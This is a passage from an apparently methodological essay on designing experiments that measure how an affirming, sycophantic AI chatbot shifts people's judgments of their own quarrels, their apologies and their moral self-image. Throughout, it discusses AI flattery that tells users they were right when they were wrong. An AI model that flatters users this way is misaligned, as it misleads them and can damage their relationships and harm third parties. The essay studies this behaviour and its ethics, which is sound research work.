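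No comparable estimate appears to exist for apologies or reconciliation. The gap could be smaller than for exercise or diet, since sending one message takes less persistence than keeping up a habit. It could be larger, because apologising is embarrassing and the other person may reject the apology. Some people will apologise without having intended to, as Marta might if she met Paul in the street and saw that he was still hurt.

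An affirming AI could also widen the gap. After one conversation, people who used Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming AI felt more strongly than users of the neutral one that they had already talked the situation through enough (*d* = 0.26). Marta might still agree that she ought to ring Paul but feel less need to do it.

Asking about an intention can also change what people do. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) note in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* that interviewing people about whether they intend to vote affects whether they vote. Asking whether Marta should apologise could likewise remind her to do so. A trial that counts real apologies should therefore ask only a random half of each group this question.

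### The same quarrel, the next one and the whole person

If Marta still thinks in three months that she was right to cancel, the effect on her judgment of that quarrel has lasted. That wouldn't show whether she judges her next quarrel differently, without consulting a chatbot, or whether she has come to think of herself as a better person.

To study the next quarrel, researchers can give everyone the same new dilemma to judge instead of waiting for people to quarrel again. Some people won't have another quarrel during the trial, and the chatbot may affect who does, so comparing only those who quarrel again would lose the benefit of random assignment. However, people will have less at stake in the dilemma than in a quarrel of their own.

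The experiment by Teng and colleagues indirectly tested such transfer. Participants also rated some misdeeds they never discussed with the persuasive chatbot, and two weeks later those ratings had not detectably changed. This suggests that people's general standards stayed much the same. But the chatbot argued for leniency in some cases and strictness in others, so any wider effects could have cancelled out.

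Researchers could use Jordan and colleagues' nine-trait scale to measure how people judge themselves as a whole, but they should expect small changes. In their study, telling people that they had become the moral person they wanted to be raised scores by only 0.11 points on the 9-point scale. Recalling a time they had deliberately harmed someone lowered scores by 0.21. If news about a person's whole moral character has so little effect, an AI's approval of one cancelled dinner will probably have less.

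A lasting change in how Marta sees the dinner therefore need not affect her moral self-image. She may already have thought of herself as a considerate friend and seen the dinner as an exception, in which case the chatbot changed only her view of the dinner. Her score could also rise without any change in how she sees herself, if the chatbot made her ideal less demanding by persuading her that good friends may cancel at short notice.

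The effect might show up in comparisons with particular people instead. In the three-week trial, people who used the affirming AI showed a weak tendency to rate themselves above specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11, *p* = 0.08). This could easily be chance, but it would take little effort to ask Marta whether she or Paul is the more considerate friend.

### Asking before the conversation

Asking people for a rating before the chat makes the estimated effect more precise but may commit them to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found large gains in precision and no sign of bias in survey experiments on politics. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated six classic political experiments in three samples totaling 13,163 people. They also recommend repeated measurement for most purposes, but found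 that it slightly weakened the effects.

Admitting that you treated a friend badly is harder than revising a view on policy, so people may hold on to a first answer about a quarrel more firmly. Researchers can test this with a Solomon four-group design, which randomly assigns people to an affirming or neutral chat and has a random half of each group rate the quarrel beforehand. If affirmation has a smaller effect among those who gave an early rating, then giving that rating reduced the effect.

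Asking participants questions early in a study can also strengthen an effect. McCambridge and colleagues describe a Norwegian trial of peer sex education training that measured condom use six months later.

| | Trained | Not trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a questionnaire first | 70% | 51% | +19 points |
| No questionnaire first | 43% | 52% | −9 points |

The training seemed to work only for students who had filled in the questionnaire, perhaps because answering it made them think about their own behaviour. But one of the four groups had only 49 people, and the pattern was no longer significant after a year. McCambridge and colleagues reviewed ten studies and found too little good evidence to say whether early questions generally bias trials.

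A Solomon design needs a large sample, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting one effect of the same size. A precaution that needs fewer people is to collect the first rating well before the chat. Jordan and colleagues had people complete their scale at least 15 hours before coming to the laboratory.

### Quarrels that change by themselves

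People who join a trial in the middle of a quarrel are likely to be angrier than usual, and many will calm down whatever they read. Some will make up, and others will stop seeing each other. These changes happen in both groups, so comparing the groups accounts for them as long as researchers follow both for the same length of time.

Reconciliation also changes what a question about repair intention measures. Suppose that after a month, 40 per cent of the neutral group and 25 per cent of the affirmed group have apologised. People who have apologised score 2 on repair intention because they have little left to do, and everyone else scores 4. The neutral group averages 3.2 and the affirmed group 3.5, so the affirmed group looks more willing to make amends even though fewer of its members have apologised.

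Researchers should therefore ask people what has happened since the chat before asking what they intend to do. Counting how many people in each full group had apologised by a fixed date would be better than dropping the settled quarrels, because the AI may have influenced which ones people settled.

### When to tell participants the truth

Experiments that mislead people normally end with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they did and why. An immediate debriefing could end the effect that later ratings are meant to track. But if the researchers wait three months, Marta may lose a friend in the meantime because of advice they designed to be one-sided. That would also hurt Paul, who never agreed to take part.

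Researchers could reduce the deception by telling everyone at the start that the AI may agree with them even when they are wrong. The warning-label experiment suggests that this notice would not spoil the trial. Similar banners did not reliably change how people judged their conflicts, although the estimates do not rule out a reduction in perceived rightness of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. For the same reason, the notice would do little to protect Marta and could not replace a proper debriefing.

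Researchers could also randomise the timing of the debriefing, giving half the participants the full explanation straight after the chat and the other half after the last rating. Comparing the two groups would show how much the explanation changes later ratings. It may change them less than researchers hope, since a simple explanation left people's impressions largely intact in the experiments by Ross and colleagues. A fuller debriefing could explain why such impressions persist and invite Marta to consider the evening from Paul's side.

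Delayed debriefing is easier to defend if researchers exclude quarrels that involve violence, children or a possible separation. They could also check in with participants regularly and tell them the truth early if a relationship seemed about to end. Participants who are told early should stay in the analysis, because removing the quarrels that went worst would make the AI look less harmful than it was.

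A safer trial would reduce affirmation instead of adding it. Researchers could recruit people who already discuss their quarrels with a chatbot, let half continue as usual, and give the other half a more balanced version. Nobody would receive more affirmation than they would have without the study, and researchers could follow people for months without having set an AI to mislead them. The results would show the effect of reducing affirmation, which may not be the reverse of the effect of introducing it.
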